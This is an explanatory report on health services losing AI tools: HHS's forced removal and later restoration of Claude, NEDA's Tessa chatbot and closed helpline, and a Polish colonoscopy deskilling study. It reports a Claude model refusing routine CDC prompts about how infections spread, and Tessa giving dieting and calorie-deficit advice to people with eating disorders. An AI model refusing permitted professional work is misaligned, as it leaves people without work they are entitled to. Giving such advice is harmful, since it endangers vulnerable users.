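The US military had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Defense Department argued that a supplier should have no veto over military operations, and that it could not trust Anthropic to leave future versions of the model intact. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes both positions. The Justice Department later argued that Anthropic's terms of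 service had become unacceptable for national security reasons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026).

President Trump issued the order in a social media post on the afternoon of Friday, 27 February. He told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. The post did not make clear which deadline applied to HHS.

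The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) chose to remove Claude quickly. The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026) reports that within an hour of the order, the HHS deputy chief AI officer told AI leaders across the department that it would disable Claude. On Monday, 2 March, HHS emailed staff to say they could no longer log in. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals, suspended access the next day. Some other agencies were still reviewing their use of Claude more than two weeks later. The military, whose dispute with Anthropic had led to the order, gave its own offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

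| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 2025 | HHS gives all staff ChatGPT |
| December 2025 | HHS gives all staff Claude as well |
| 27 February 2026 | The president orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |
| 2 March | HHS staff can no longer log in to Claude |
| 26 March | A federal court in California blocks the order, with effect a week later |
| By 6 April | Federal workers learn that they can log in again |
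| 27 August | The same court rules that the order was unconstitutional retaliation |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the military's separate exclusion of Anthropic |
| October | HHS plans a new contract to keep Claude |

HHS could probably have argued that it qualified for the six months. But officials had more to fear from defying the president by waiting than from annoying their staff by removing Claude too quickly. Their haste is easy to understand, even though nothing in the dispute suggested that using Claude for a few more days would endanger public health.

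On 2 March the department also asked employees to identify what depended on Claude and what could replace it. A current inventory would have listed both before the weekend. Without one, staff had to work this out after losing access to Claude.

### Did staff lose their work?

An HHS leader who spoke anonymously to The Hill said thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, and that "everybody's work was lost". The leader accepted that staff had equivalent tools but called the shutdown a waste of public money.

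Official messages were more reassuring. In an email on 27 February, the deputy chief AI officer said HHS would preserve users' histories, FedScoop reported. A later message described access to Claude as "temporarily disabled". When Claude returned in April, HHS told staff that their earlier conversations and data had also been restored, according to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion': Federal workers can access Claude AI again*.

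Both accounts can be largely true. The leader was speaking in March, when nobody could open an old chat and the White House was reportedly considering a further order against Anthropic. An employee with a half-written program and a deadline that month had lost the work, and getting it back in April was not much use. But the later emails suggest that HHS had not deleted the chats. It is unclear whether employees got every coding project back, particularly any that ran through other software.

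HHS could have avoided some of this by keeping old conversations readable while blocking new questions. Parkview Health's read-only backup of patient records works on the same principle. Staff could then have copied out their prompts, code and drafts without sending new work to Anthropic.

Some staff also lost the benefit of their training. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes an FDA employee who said that the agency had spent a year teaching its reviewers to write prompts, and that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The employee considered Claude far better than the alternatives for reviewing studies, writing regulatory documents and coding in R, a language for statistics.

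That is probably an exaggeration. A reviewer who has learned to give a language model the relevant documents, specify the format of an answer and check it against the source can do the same with Gemini. Knowledge of how one particular model behaves, such as which instructions it tends not to follow and which tables it misreads, is less transferable. The employee also spoke within days of the announcement, and was predicting harm before anyone had much experience with the alternatives.

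### The missing measurements

No published measure appears to show whether drug reviews or public health work slowed during the five weeks. HHS had not answered questions about the effect on the FDA when Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* was published. The article suggests that losing Claude could hinder the FDA's efforts to speed up reviews, but it also mentions several delays from before the withdrawal. A late decision in the spring of 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the withdrawal slowed reviews.

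The time lost can be estimated only roughly, because all the inputs are guesses. Suppose that 5,000 people used Claude regularly, that it saved each of them two hours a week, and that ChatGPT or Gemini saved them an hour and a half. Over five weeks, the difference comes to 12,500 hours. If each person also spent four hours recreating prompts, code and drafts, that adds 20,000 hours. The total is about 16 years of one person's full-time work, which is small for a department with tens of thousands of employees. Under these assumptions, the department lost more time because the withdrawal was abrupt than because the models differed in quality. A week's notice might have saved most of the 20,000 hours.

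An average could also hide a serious delay in one office. If a small team had built its analysis of outbreak data around Claude, a five-week interruption would matter more to that team than losing half an hour a week would to everyone else.

HHS could study the effects of losing an AI tool better than most organisations that have withdrawn one, because it switched Claude off and then on again. Its systems probably recorded who used Claude heavily in February. If the withdrawal slowed work, output should have fallen more in March among heavy users than among light users, and recovered more in April. A seasonal change in workload, or a staff shortage affecting everyone, would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The comparison would miss any decline in quality unless someone also reviewed samples of the work.

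### Elsa's change of model

The FDA also had its own AI platform, Elsa, launched in the summer of 2025 to help staff review new products. Developers first built it on Claude, according to a STAT report cited by Fierce Biotech. By March 2026 it also offered Gemini. The FDA employee who spoke to NOTUS could still use Claude through Elsa just after receiving the email that ended access elsewhere. A banner on an internal website announced that Gemini would become Elsa's main model and encouraged staff to start trying it while both models remained available.

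This was a much better way to withdraw a model because staff could discover the differences between Claude and Gemini before they had to rely on the substitute. A reviewer could give Gemini a familiar task, compare its answer with Claude's and keep using Claude if the new answer was poor. The reviewer also stayed in the same program, whereas someone moving from Claude to ChatGPT had to start again in another one. The employee was still unimpressed with Gemini and doubted that it could analyse complex study reports.

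Elsa may have had more time only because removing a model from inside another product takes more work than blocking everyone's logins to Claude, which HHS could do with a single change. The department told staff that it was waiting for guidance on applications that use Anthropic's technology. Some contractors did not know whether the order covered software they used internally. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, one company with an Anthropic contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its FDA work. The court did not name the company, whose work may have had nothing to do with Elsa.

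The State Department had also built its internal chatbot to run on more than one model, an approach that a source told FedScoop the president's order had vindicated. It was unclear whether two NASA chatbots had any alternative to Claude. TechRadar reported that the State Department's chatbot moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and that its information now stopped at May 2024. That was 21 months before the switch. If a medicines regulator made the same change, a reviewer who asked about recent guidance could get a fluent answer describing rules that no longer applied.

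### Why a new model needs new tests

A tool built on a language model usually combines the user's question with its own standing instructions and any relevant documents, then sends everything to the model. It displays the answer or passes it to other software. Engineers can sometimes redirect these requests to a different model in an afternoon. Because the screen looks the same to users, the change can seem like routine maintenance.

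Prompts are the first thing to check, because people refine them by trial and error on one model. The instruction "list the serious side effects" may produce a plain list from one model and an essay with caveats from another. A person can use either, but software written to read a list may fail or drop part of the answer.

Models also differ in what they refuse to answer, even when they come from the same company. In 2025 the CDC was using the general commercial version of Claude, not the government version, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and the court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. A question about how a dangerous infection spreads is routine at the CDC, but a model with safeguards for the general public may flag it as suspicious. A test using everyday office questions would not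 reveal these refusals.

A health service needs to check a replacement tool's accuracy on the task it will actually do, and a single score is not enough. Suppose the FDA has 200 study reports in which experts have marked the serious side effects. Claude and Gemini each miss side effects in 20 reports, but only four of those reports are the same. Although their scores are identical, Gemini has missed side effects in 16 reports that Claude handled correctly. Reviewers who have learned where Claude tends to make mistakes will now be checking the wrong places.

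A small test can also fail to detect a real decline. If the old model misses side effects in 5% of reports and the new one in 8%, the new model makes 60% more errors. Testing each model on a different set of reports would take about 1,000 reports per model to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Testing both models on the same reports would take about 260 if the new model makes all the old one's errors plus some of its own. An agency that saves the old model's answers to a fixed set of test reports can still compare the two models on the same reports after a ban.

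The tool must also record the name and version of the model that produced each answer, because a look-back depends on such records, as it did with QRISK2. If the FDA learned in 2027 that one of Elsa's models had been misreading dosage tables, it could use these records to check only the reviews that used that model. Without them, it would have to check every review from the months when both models were available.

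A service has to do this testing for ordinary upgrades anyway, which limits the extra work. Anthropic trains a new Claude model to replace a deployed one rather than adjusting it bit by bit. According to the court, cloud providers and the military test each new model before it goes into operational use. A health agency that already does this could run the same tests on a competitor's model each time. It would then know how the replacement performs if it had to switch over a weekend.

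### Claude's return

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on 26 March, barred the agencies in the case from carrying out the president's order. Lin delayed the effect of her decision by seven days. On 3 April the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, announced that it was restoring Anthropic to its earlier position in government purchasing and shared AI services. On 6 April Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that workers were being told their access had been restored.

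Neither HHS nor its contractors could be sure Claude's return would last. In The Hill's *White House, Pentagon drift apart on Anthropic fight* (2026), an industry source working inside federal agencies said that most providers were waiting for clarity while preparing to move to other models if necessary. Keeping two options ready costs money, so the uncertainty remained expensive after access was restored.

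Lin made her decision final on 27 August. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. HHS lost on those constitutional claims but won on another claim, because Anthropic had not shown that the department's steps against Claude amounted to a final decision. The ruling stops agencies from carrying out the president's order, but HHS can still lawfully drop Claude for reasons such as price or quality.

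Anthropic lost a second case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted 2–1 to uphold the military's exclusion of the company under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The Californian ruling remained in effect.

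The two courts interpreted different definitions of a "supply chain risk". The law in the Californian case refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The law in the Washington case mentions sabotage but also covers a supplier that might "manipulate" a system to "deny" its use. The majority decided that these words do not require bad intentions. The dissenting judge thought the law covered deception, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, warns that the decision creates uncertainty for any commercial supplier. The association has an interest in a narrow definition because its members sell to the government, but the concern is reasonable. Many AI companies limit how customers may use their products, and under the majority's reading an agency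 might treat such a limit as a security risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would concern the military's exclusion of Anthropic, so HHS could continue using Claude in the meantime.

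HHS evidently wanted to keep using Claude. Its $1 deal was due to end on 31 October, and FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reported that the department planned to give Anthropic a contract without inviting other bids. *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026) describes the contract's purpose as keeping Claude running for the department's workforce. HHS had cut off the same product over a weekend less than eight months earlier. The end of the discount may also make it harder to keep a second assistant as a fallback. That is easy to justify at $1 a year, but at commercial prices a budget officer may ask why staff need both.

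### The June shutdown

A government decision can make a model unavailable even to hospitals that the US government doesn't run. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, because of cybersecurity concerns, Newsday reported. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it could not reliably check every user's nationality.

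Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Anthropic had announced the model's return the night before, 18 days after the restrictions began. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* also reports that the dispute lasted weeks.

It is unclear whether the shutdown disrupted any health service. The restrictions covered only the two models, so tools running on older versions of Claude could presumably continue. Fable 5 was also new, so a hospital that tests models carefully before using them would have been less likely to depend on it. A hospital was at greater risk if its vendor had quickly moved a product to the newest model, perhaps without telling customers.

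Such a hospital would have been in a weaker position than HHS, which knew it was using Claude, controlled the logins and had other assistants in place. A hospital in Europe using a note-writing product might not have known which company's model drafted its notes, and would have had no say in an American decision on exports. Unless the vendor had another model connected and tested, doctors would have had to write their own notes for 18 days, without knowing at the start how long the outage would last. When the restrictions ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to organisations in the United States that the government had approved.

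## An eating-disorder charity that closed its helpline and then withdrew its chatbot

HHS staff who lost Claude could open ChatGPT the same morning. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was already closing its alternative, a helpline, when it withdrew a chatbot called Tessa on 30 May 2023. The helpline was due to close two days later, and NEDA had expected Tessa to succeed it. NEDA is a charity, not a health service, but its case shows what happens when an organisation closes the human alternative to a tool and then has to withdraw the tool. Tessa originally sent prewritten messages, and its supplier later added generative AI.

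### The helpline

NEDA started the helpline in 1999. Staff and volunteers answered calls, texts and online messages, explained eating disorders and directed people to treatment. Harper (2025), a former staff member, writes in *We Organized Our Nonprofit and Lost Our Jobs* that it was the charity's only direct service. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. The helpline had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and 90 to 165 volunteers at any time. That is about 1,350 users a week, or roughly ten per volunteer.

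Many of the volunteers had recovered from an eating disorder. Many callers had never told anyone about their illness, and Harper told Wells (2023) that callers would ask whether they had reached a real person or a robot.

Contacts to the helpline more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic and stayed high afterwards. More of them involved suicide, self-harm or child abuse. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and a reply to a message could take 6 to 11 days. Staff were burning out and leaving.

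The paid staff organised a union. The US labour board's case record, *National Eating Disorders Association* (NLRB, 2023), lists five eligible voters, four votes in favour and none against. On 27 March 2023 the staff formally notified NEDA that the labour board had certified the result. Four days later the chair of NEDA's board told them on a call that the helpline would close, with a "transition to Tessa" around 1 June.

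NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with the closure. Its managers said that volunteers without crisis training could not safely handle suicidal callers, and that new duties to report abuse and self-harm had raised the charity's legal risk and insurance premiums. A vice president told Fortune (2023) that waits of a week or more were unacceptable. Harper called the closure union busting in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023).

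The timing makes Harper's account hard to dismiss, but the strain on the helpline was also real and had been building for three years. The labour board never ruled on the matter. It approved the withdrawal of both charges against the charity on 31 May, according to NLRB's *NEDA* (2023) and NLRB's file on an earlier charge. Whatever the motive, the closure did little to solve the problem of crisis calls, because suicidal people would still contact NEDA and a chatbot was less likely than a volunteer to notice that they were suicidal.

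### What Tessa was for

Researchers built Tessa with funding from NEDA to deliver a prevention course called Body Positive. An earlier online version had worked better when a human moderator encouraged participants, but each moderator spent over 45 minutes with them, which made the course too expensive to offer widely. Tessa imitated the moderator at lower cost, leading users through an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as media images, exercise and critical comments, at a suggested pace of two a week.

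This version of Tessa was rule-based, meaning it chose its replies from text the researchers had written in advance. It could not invent advice, but it often misunderstood people. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe what happened when 2,409 people tried it. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated the user on the hard work. Another user wrote about "hurting myself" with negative conversations about bodies, and the phrase set off a module for suicidal users, which repeated its questions until the user gave up.

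The researchers fixed such problems by reading the conversations every month and rewriting the replies. After March 2020 they found only minor errors. They still advised reviewing a finished chatbot regularly, because any later change could introduce new faults.

### The trial behind it

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomized trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 352 women the chatbot, Tessa, and put the other 348 on a waiting list. Six months later, concern about weight and shape had fallen further in the Tessa group, by 0.19 standard deviations. This means the average Tessa user did better than about 58% of the women on the waiting list, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The researchers found no difference between the groups in depression, anxiety or acceptance of thinness as an ideal.

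The result for new eating disorders was more impressive. The odds of remaining free of one were 2.13 times as high with Tessa as on the waiting list (plausible range 1.26 to 3.59). If 80% of the waiting group had stayed free of a disorder, about 90% of Tessa users would have. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist who advised NEDA on research, told MDedge that a waiting list is a weak comparison because it cannot show whether Tessa is better than other kinds of help.

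None of this tested Tessa as a replacement for a helpline, which had different users and a different job:

| | Trial of Tessa | NEDA's helpline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Women at high risk of an eating disorder, average age 21 | Anyone, including children, parents and people already ill |
| Service | Eight scripted conversations in a fixed order | Answers to the caller's own questions, and a referral |
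| Sign of success | Less concern about weight and shape, and no new disorder | The caller finds treatment or gets urgent help |

While developing Tessa, Chan and colleagues excluded women who screened positive for an eating disorder and gave them NEDA's helpline details. The helpline was therefore the safeguard for people Tessa did not suit. NEDA nevertheless agreed to offer Tessa to visitors who screened positive as well as to those at risk, the trial's lead researcher, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, told MDedge. She also told WHYY that Tessa, unlike the helpline, was not an open-ended listener.

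### The upgrade and the harmful advice

X2AI, the company that ran Tessa, later became Cass. In 2022 it gave Tessa what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new replies. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that NEDA and Cass disagree about whether the charity knew about the change. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said the charity had never heard of it and would have refused. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson said the arrangement had left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Either way, the chatbot on NEDA's website was no longer the version tested in the trial.

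In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. Tessa offered tips on "healthy eating habits". When Maxwell asked for more, it recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This advice encourages the illness in someone with anorexia, though a doctor might give similar advice to an overweight patient. TheWrap reported that NEDA blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot, but any visitor might ask Maxwell's opening question.

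NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots. Thompson said in The Washington Times (2023) that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that NEDA had not seen such replies before. But in October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder charity had sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa divided snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones. Rauws said those replies came from the original script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied this. Rauws also said that Tessa generated an unsuitable answer early in 2023 and that NEDA reported it to Cass, but Thompson did not recognise the incident.

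If Rauws is right about the script, switching off the generative feature would not have made Tessa safe. NEDA received at least one warning about Tessa's food advice five months before it told staff that Tessa would take over.

### What callers could do next

The helpline had stopped accepting new requests in May, while Tessa was still running. It formally closed on 1 June, according to the workers' statement in Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (2023). NEDA still offered a screening questionnaire, a map of treatment providers and pages of information, and it directed people in crisis to 988, the national suicide and crisis line. Thompson said on 7 June that people had confused two separate decisions, closing the helpline and promoting Tessa, but this is hard to reconcile with the March announcement.

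NEDA has not reopened the helpline. In October 2026 its website offered the questionnaire and the treatment finder, but its menus listed neither a helpline nor Tessa. NEDA's *Get Help* page refers callers to other charities. One of them, ANAD, provides emotional support and referrals. According to UNC's *National Eating Disorder Association (NEDA)*, students and staff at the University of North Carolina can speak to a therapist at another, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders.

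Some callers may be better off, since ANAD's phone line is open 60 hours a week and the National Alliance's 50, compared with 46 for NEDA's old one. No one seems to have published figures on how many of NEDA's callers found these services, or whether the charities had enough people to answer their calls.

Some people will still be calling the old number, and they may not try another helpline when they find this one closed. NAMI's *How can I get help/support for an eating disorder?*, a page from one of the largest American mental health charities, still listed the number in October 2025, more than two years after the helpline closed. ShareNM's *Eating Disorders Helpline (NEDA)*, an entry in a New Mexico directory, still listed it with opening hours in March 2026.

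### Why a helpline is slow to rebuild

NEDA's paid helpline staff were due to lose their jobs on 1 June, so when its chatbot, Tessa, failed on 30 May, the charity could still have asked them to stay. In The American Prospect, the journalist Meisenzahl criticises NEDA for closing the helpline altogether instead of rehiring them. After that week, NEDA would have had to recruit again to reopen the helpline.

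Suppose NEDA needed two months to hire two supervisors, and each could then train 15 volunteers a month. Reaching 120 volunteers would take another four months, or six in total. That is probably optimistic, since the new supervisors would also have to learn the work, and people who had watched NEDA dismiss the previous team might hesitate to join. NEDA's problem was more basic than the feared deskilling of the Polish endoscopists, because its helpline had no staff left.

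Tessa would have needed supervision even if it had succeeded. Chan and colleagues spent up to 60 hours reading the conversations of their 2,409 users. At the same rate, checking conversations with 70,000 people a year would take about 1,700 hours, close to one full-time job. A charity that dismisses everyone who understands its callers has nobody suitable for that job, and may not notice when the tool needs withdrawing. NEDA withdrew Tessa only after an outsider complained on social media.

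NEDA could have kept its old phone number and forwarded calls to a partner charity at little cost, if the partner had agreed to take them. The number is valuable because people find it through thousands of leaflets, websites and school counsellors, and a new one would take years to become as well known.

### Running both services for a time

Faith Fischetti, a volunteer, asked WHYY why NEDA could not have both a 24-hour chatbot and a helpline run by people. Even an organisation that wants to replace its staff can run both services until the new one has been shown to work for the same users.

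How long that takes depends on how rare the dangerous errors are. If one user in 1,000 receives harmful advice, a service needs about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Even if none of Tessa's first 2,500 users had received harmful advice, the true rate could have been as high as one in 830, or 84 people a year among 70,000 annual users.

If a tenth of the helpline's weekly users had tried Tessa first, NEDA would have reached 3,000 users in about 22 weeks. Reading their conversations would have taken about 75 hours at the rate of Chan and colleagues. The larger expense would have been keeping the helpline open for those 22 weeks, at roughly $200,000 before insurance, assuming seven paid staff at $70,000 a year each, including overheads. NEDA spent about $2.5 million in total in 2024, so this would have been a serious expense, but a bearable one for a service that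 70,000 people used.

Besides costing money, a parallel period would have kept volunteers handling emergencies that NEDA believed were beyond their training. NEDA could have reduced the danger by transferring crisis calls to 988 and keeping the volunteers for information and referrals, although they would still have needed training to recognise a crisis. Staff who know their jobs will end in five months may also leave early, so the employer might have to pay them extra to stay.

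Running both services in parallel also does little good if the closing date is already fixed. Tessa and the helpline had operated together since at least October 2022, and NEDA closed the helpline despite a clear warning from that period. For the overlap to be useful, NEDA would have needed to decide beforehand what results would keep the helpline open and who would check them.

A successful trial period would not have protected callers from an upgrade the following month either. Tessa passed its randomized trial before Cass changed the software. Each substantial change calls for another period of close review, with some human service still available. Scripted chatbots can be useful alongside such a service. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one now in public use that offers education and short therapeutic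 exercises. If a chatbot like that fails, its users lose a course but can still ring someone, provided the helpline has stayed open.

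## Polish endoscopists working without AI after getting used to it

NEDA had trouble going back to its helpline because the people who ran it were leaving. A hospital that loses an AI tool usually keeps its staff, so its fallback depends on whether they can still work as well as they did before. The most direct evidence comes from bowel examinations. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that 19 experienced Polish doctors detected precancerous growths less often without AI once they had begun using it on other days. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, but other changes that winter might. A later Norwegian trial, which took the AI away completely, found no clear loss of skill.

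### How AI helps in a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back while checking the lining for growths called polyps. Many polyps are adenomas, which are benign but can turn into cancer, and removing them prevents the disease.

The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer later. The measure is crude because a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one. It also doesn't count the adenomas the doctor missed. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a review, reports that doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice.

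The AI is a neural network trained on images in which experts have marked the polyps. It analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides what to do about it. The AI can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to clean the lining and look behind its folds.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites pooled results from 44 randomized trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when using AI and 36.7% without it. Results from everyday practice vary more. Zhou's own unit at Stanford tried an AI system for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without, and did not keep it. A unit with results like these would lose little if it had to stop using AI.

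### The fall in detection

Four Polish centres introduced an Olympus AI system in late 2021 as part of a trial. The AI then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in about the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system. Every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

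Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate they would have found adenomas in about 184 patients, about 39 more than they did, or one in every 17 examined. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

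The researchers also calculated an odds ratio. The odds are the number of patients with an adenoma found, divided by the number with none found. They were 226 to 569 (0.40) before and 145 to 503 (0.29) after, and dividing the second by the first gives a ratio of 0.73. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and warning symptoms, and for differences between doctors, the ratio was 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89.

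The doctors do not seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) per examination before getting used to AI and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. But advanced adenomas are rare, so the figures are also compatible with a fall of almost half in the rate at which doctors found them.

The detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, hard-to-see growths that can also become cancer. In a letter to the journal, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that AI does little to help doctors find them. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that the decline might have been larger if they had counted these lesions, because spotting them takes more concentration.

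### What else changed that winter

Budzyń and colleagues found that detection fell, but they had no comparison centres that went without AI throughout, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall.

The biggest change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and 734 of the 1,382 used AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work could have left doctors tired or short of time.

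The increase in workload was probably smaller than it looks. The study includes only diagnostic examinations, and the extra ones took up time that doctors had previously spent on screening. The four centres also contributed nearly equal numbers of examinations before AI (197, 198, 199 and 201), so the researchers may have collected about 200 from each, although they say they included every eligible examination.

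Tiredness doesn't always reduce detection, either. At a Montreal hospital, doctors without AI found adenomas in 39.4% of their first three patients of the day and 40.9% of later ones, according to *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*. With AI, the rate dropped from 49.9% to 39.9%. But a busy winter may affect doctors differently from a long day, and the Polish researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they had started to hurry.

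A more serious possibility is that the patients changed. Those seen after AI was introduced were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. Over the whole study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell from 55% to 49%, which would fit the median ages, detection would drop by about 1.2 percentage points. The extra men would add about half a point. Age and sex would therefore explain less than one point of the six-point fall.

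The patients from the waiting list may have differed in ways that the researchers did not record. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods. If the additional patients made up 42% of the total and doctors kept finding adenomas in everyone else at the old rate, they would have to have found adenomas in only about 14% of the additional patients, half the usual rate, to explain the whole fall. That seems too low for people of nearly the same age, but a smaller difference could explain part of the fall.

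The season is unlikely to have caused the difference directly, since adenomas grow too slowly to be more common in autumn than in winter. But it could have affected which patients kept their appointments and which staff were off sick. The researchers compared one autumn with one winter, so they cannot separate such effects from the effect of AI.

Zhou also points out that it is unclear whether the trial randomly assigned every patient examined without AI. Because the system switched on and off automatically, doctors could not choose to use it for a particular patient. Staff who knew the schedule could have booked some patients for AI days, but there is no evidence that they did.

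The results with AI switched on are a further reason for caution. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Detection could have been lower both with and without AI because the new patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had become less attentive on all days.

The size of the fall varied between centres:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in percentage points |
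| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

The two centres that started highest fell furthest. This could be regression to the mean, since a centre that had a lucky autumn will tend to do less well in the winter. But luck should also have made some low-scoring centres improve, and none did. The researchers told MDedge that a fall in several centres and among most doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". That is a good argument against chance, but it doesn't rule out the suspension of screening as a cause, because that also affected every centre.

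In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. Some decline in unaided detection is plausible, but the effect of AI was probably smaller than six points.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. The study includes 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 per doctor, and the doctors had been practising for almost 28 years on average. They also still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

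Marcin Romańczyk, who helped lead the study, told Fortune (2025) that he suspected overreliance on AI. The researchers cite an eye-tracking experiment that suggests a possible mechanism. Doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for a box to appear. Doctors who get used to searching this way may keep doing it when the AI is off.

In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the whole lining and deciding which growths matter. This may be sensible while the AI is running, but it becomes a problem when a hospital loses the AI and has done nothing to keep doctors in practice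 at spotting polyps themselves.

The difference between a habit and a lost skill matters for a hospital planning for a withdrawal. Doctors might correct a habit within days if they know the AI has gone and someone reminds them to search the whole screen, but restoring a lost skill takes retraining. The Polish study can't show whether the doctors needed a reminder or retraining, because they knew they would have the AI back on another day.

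### A trial that took the AI away

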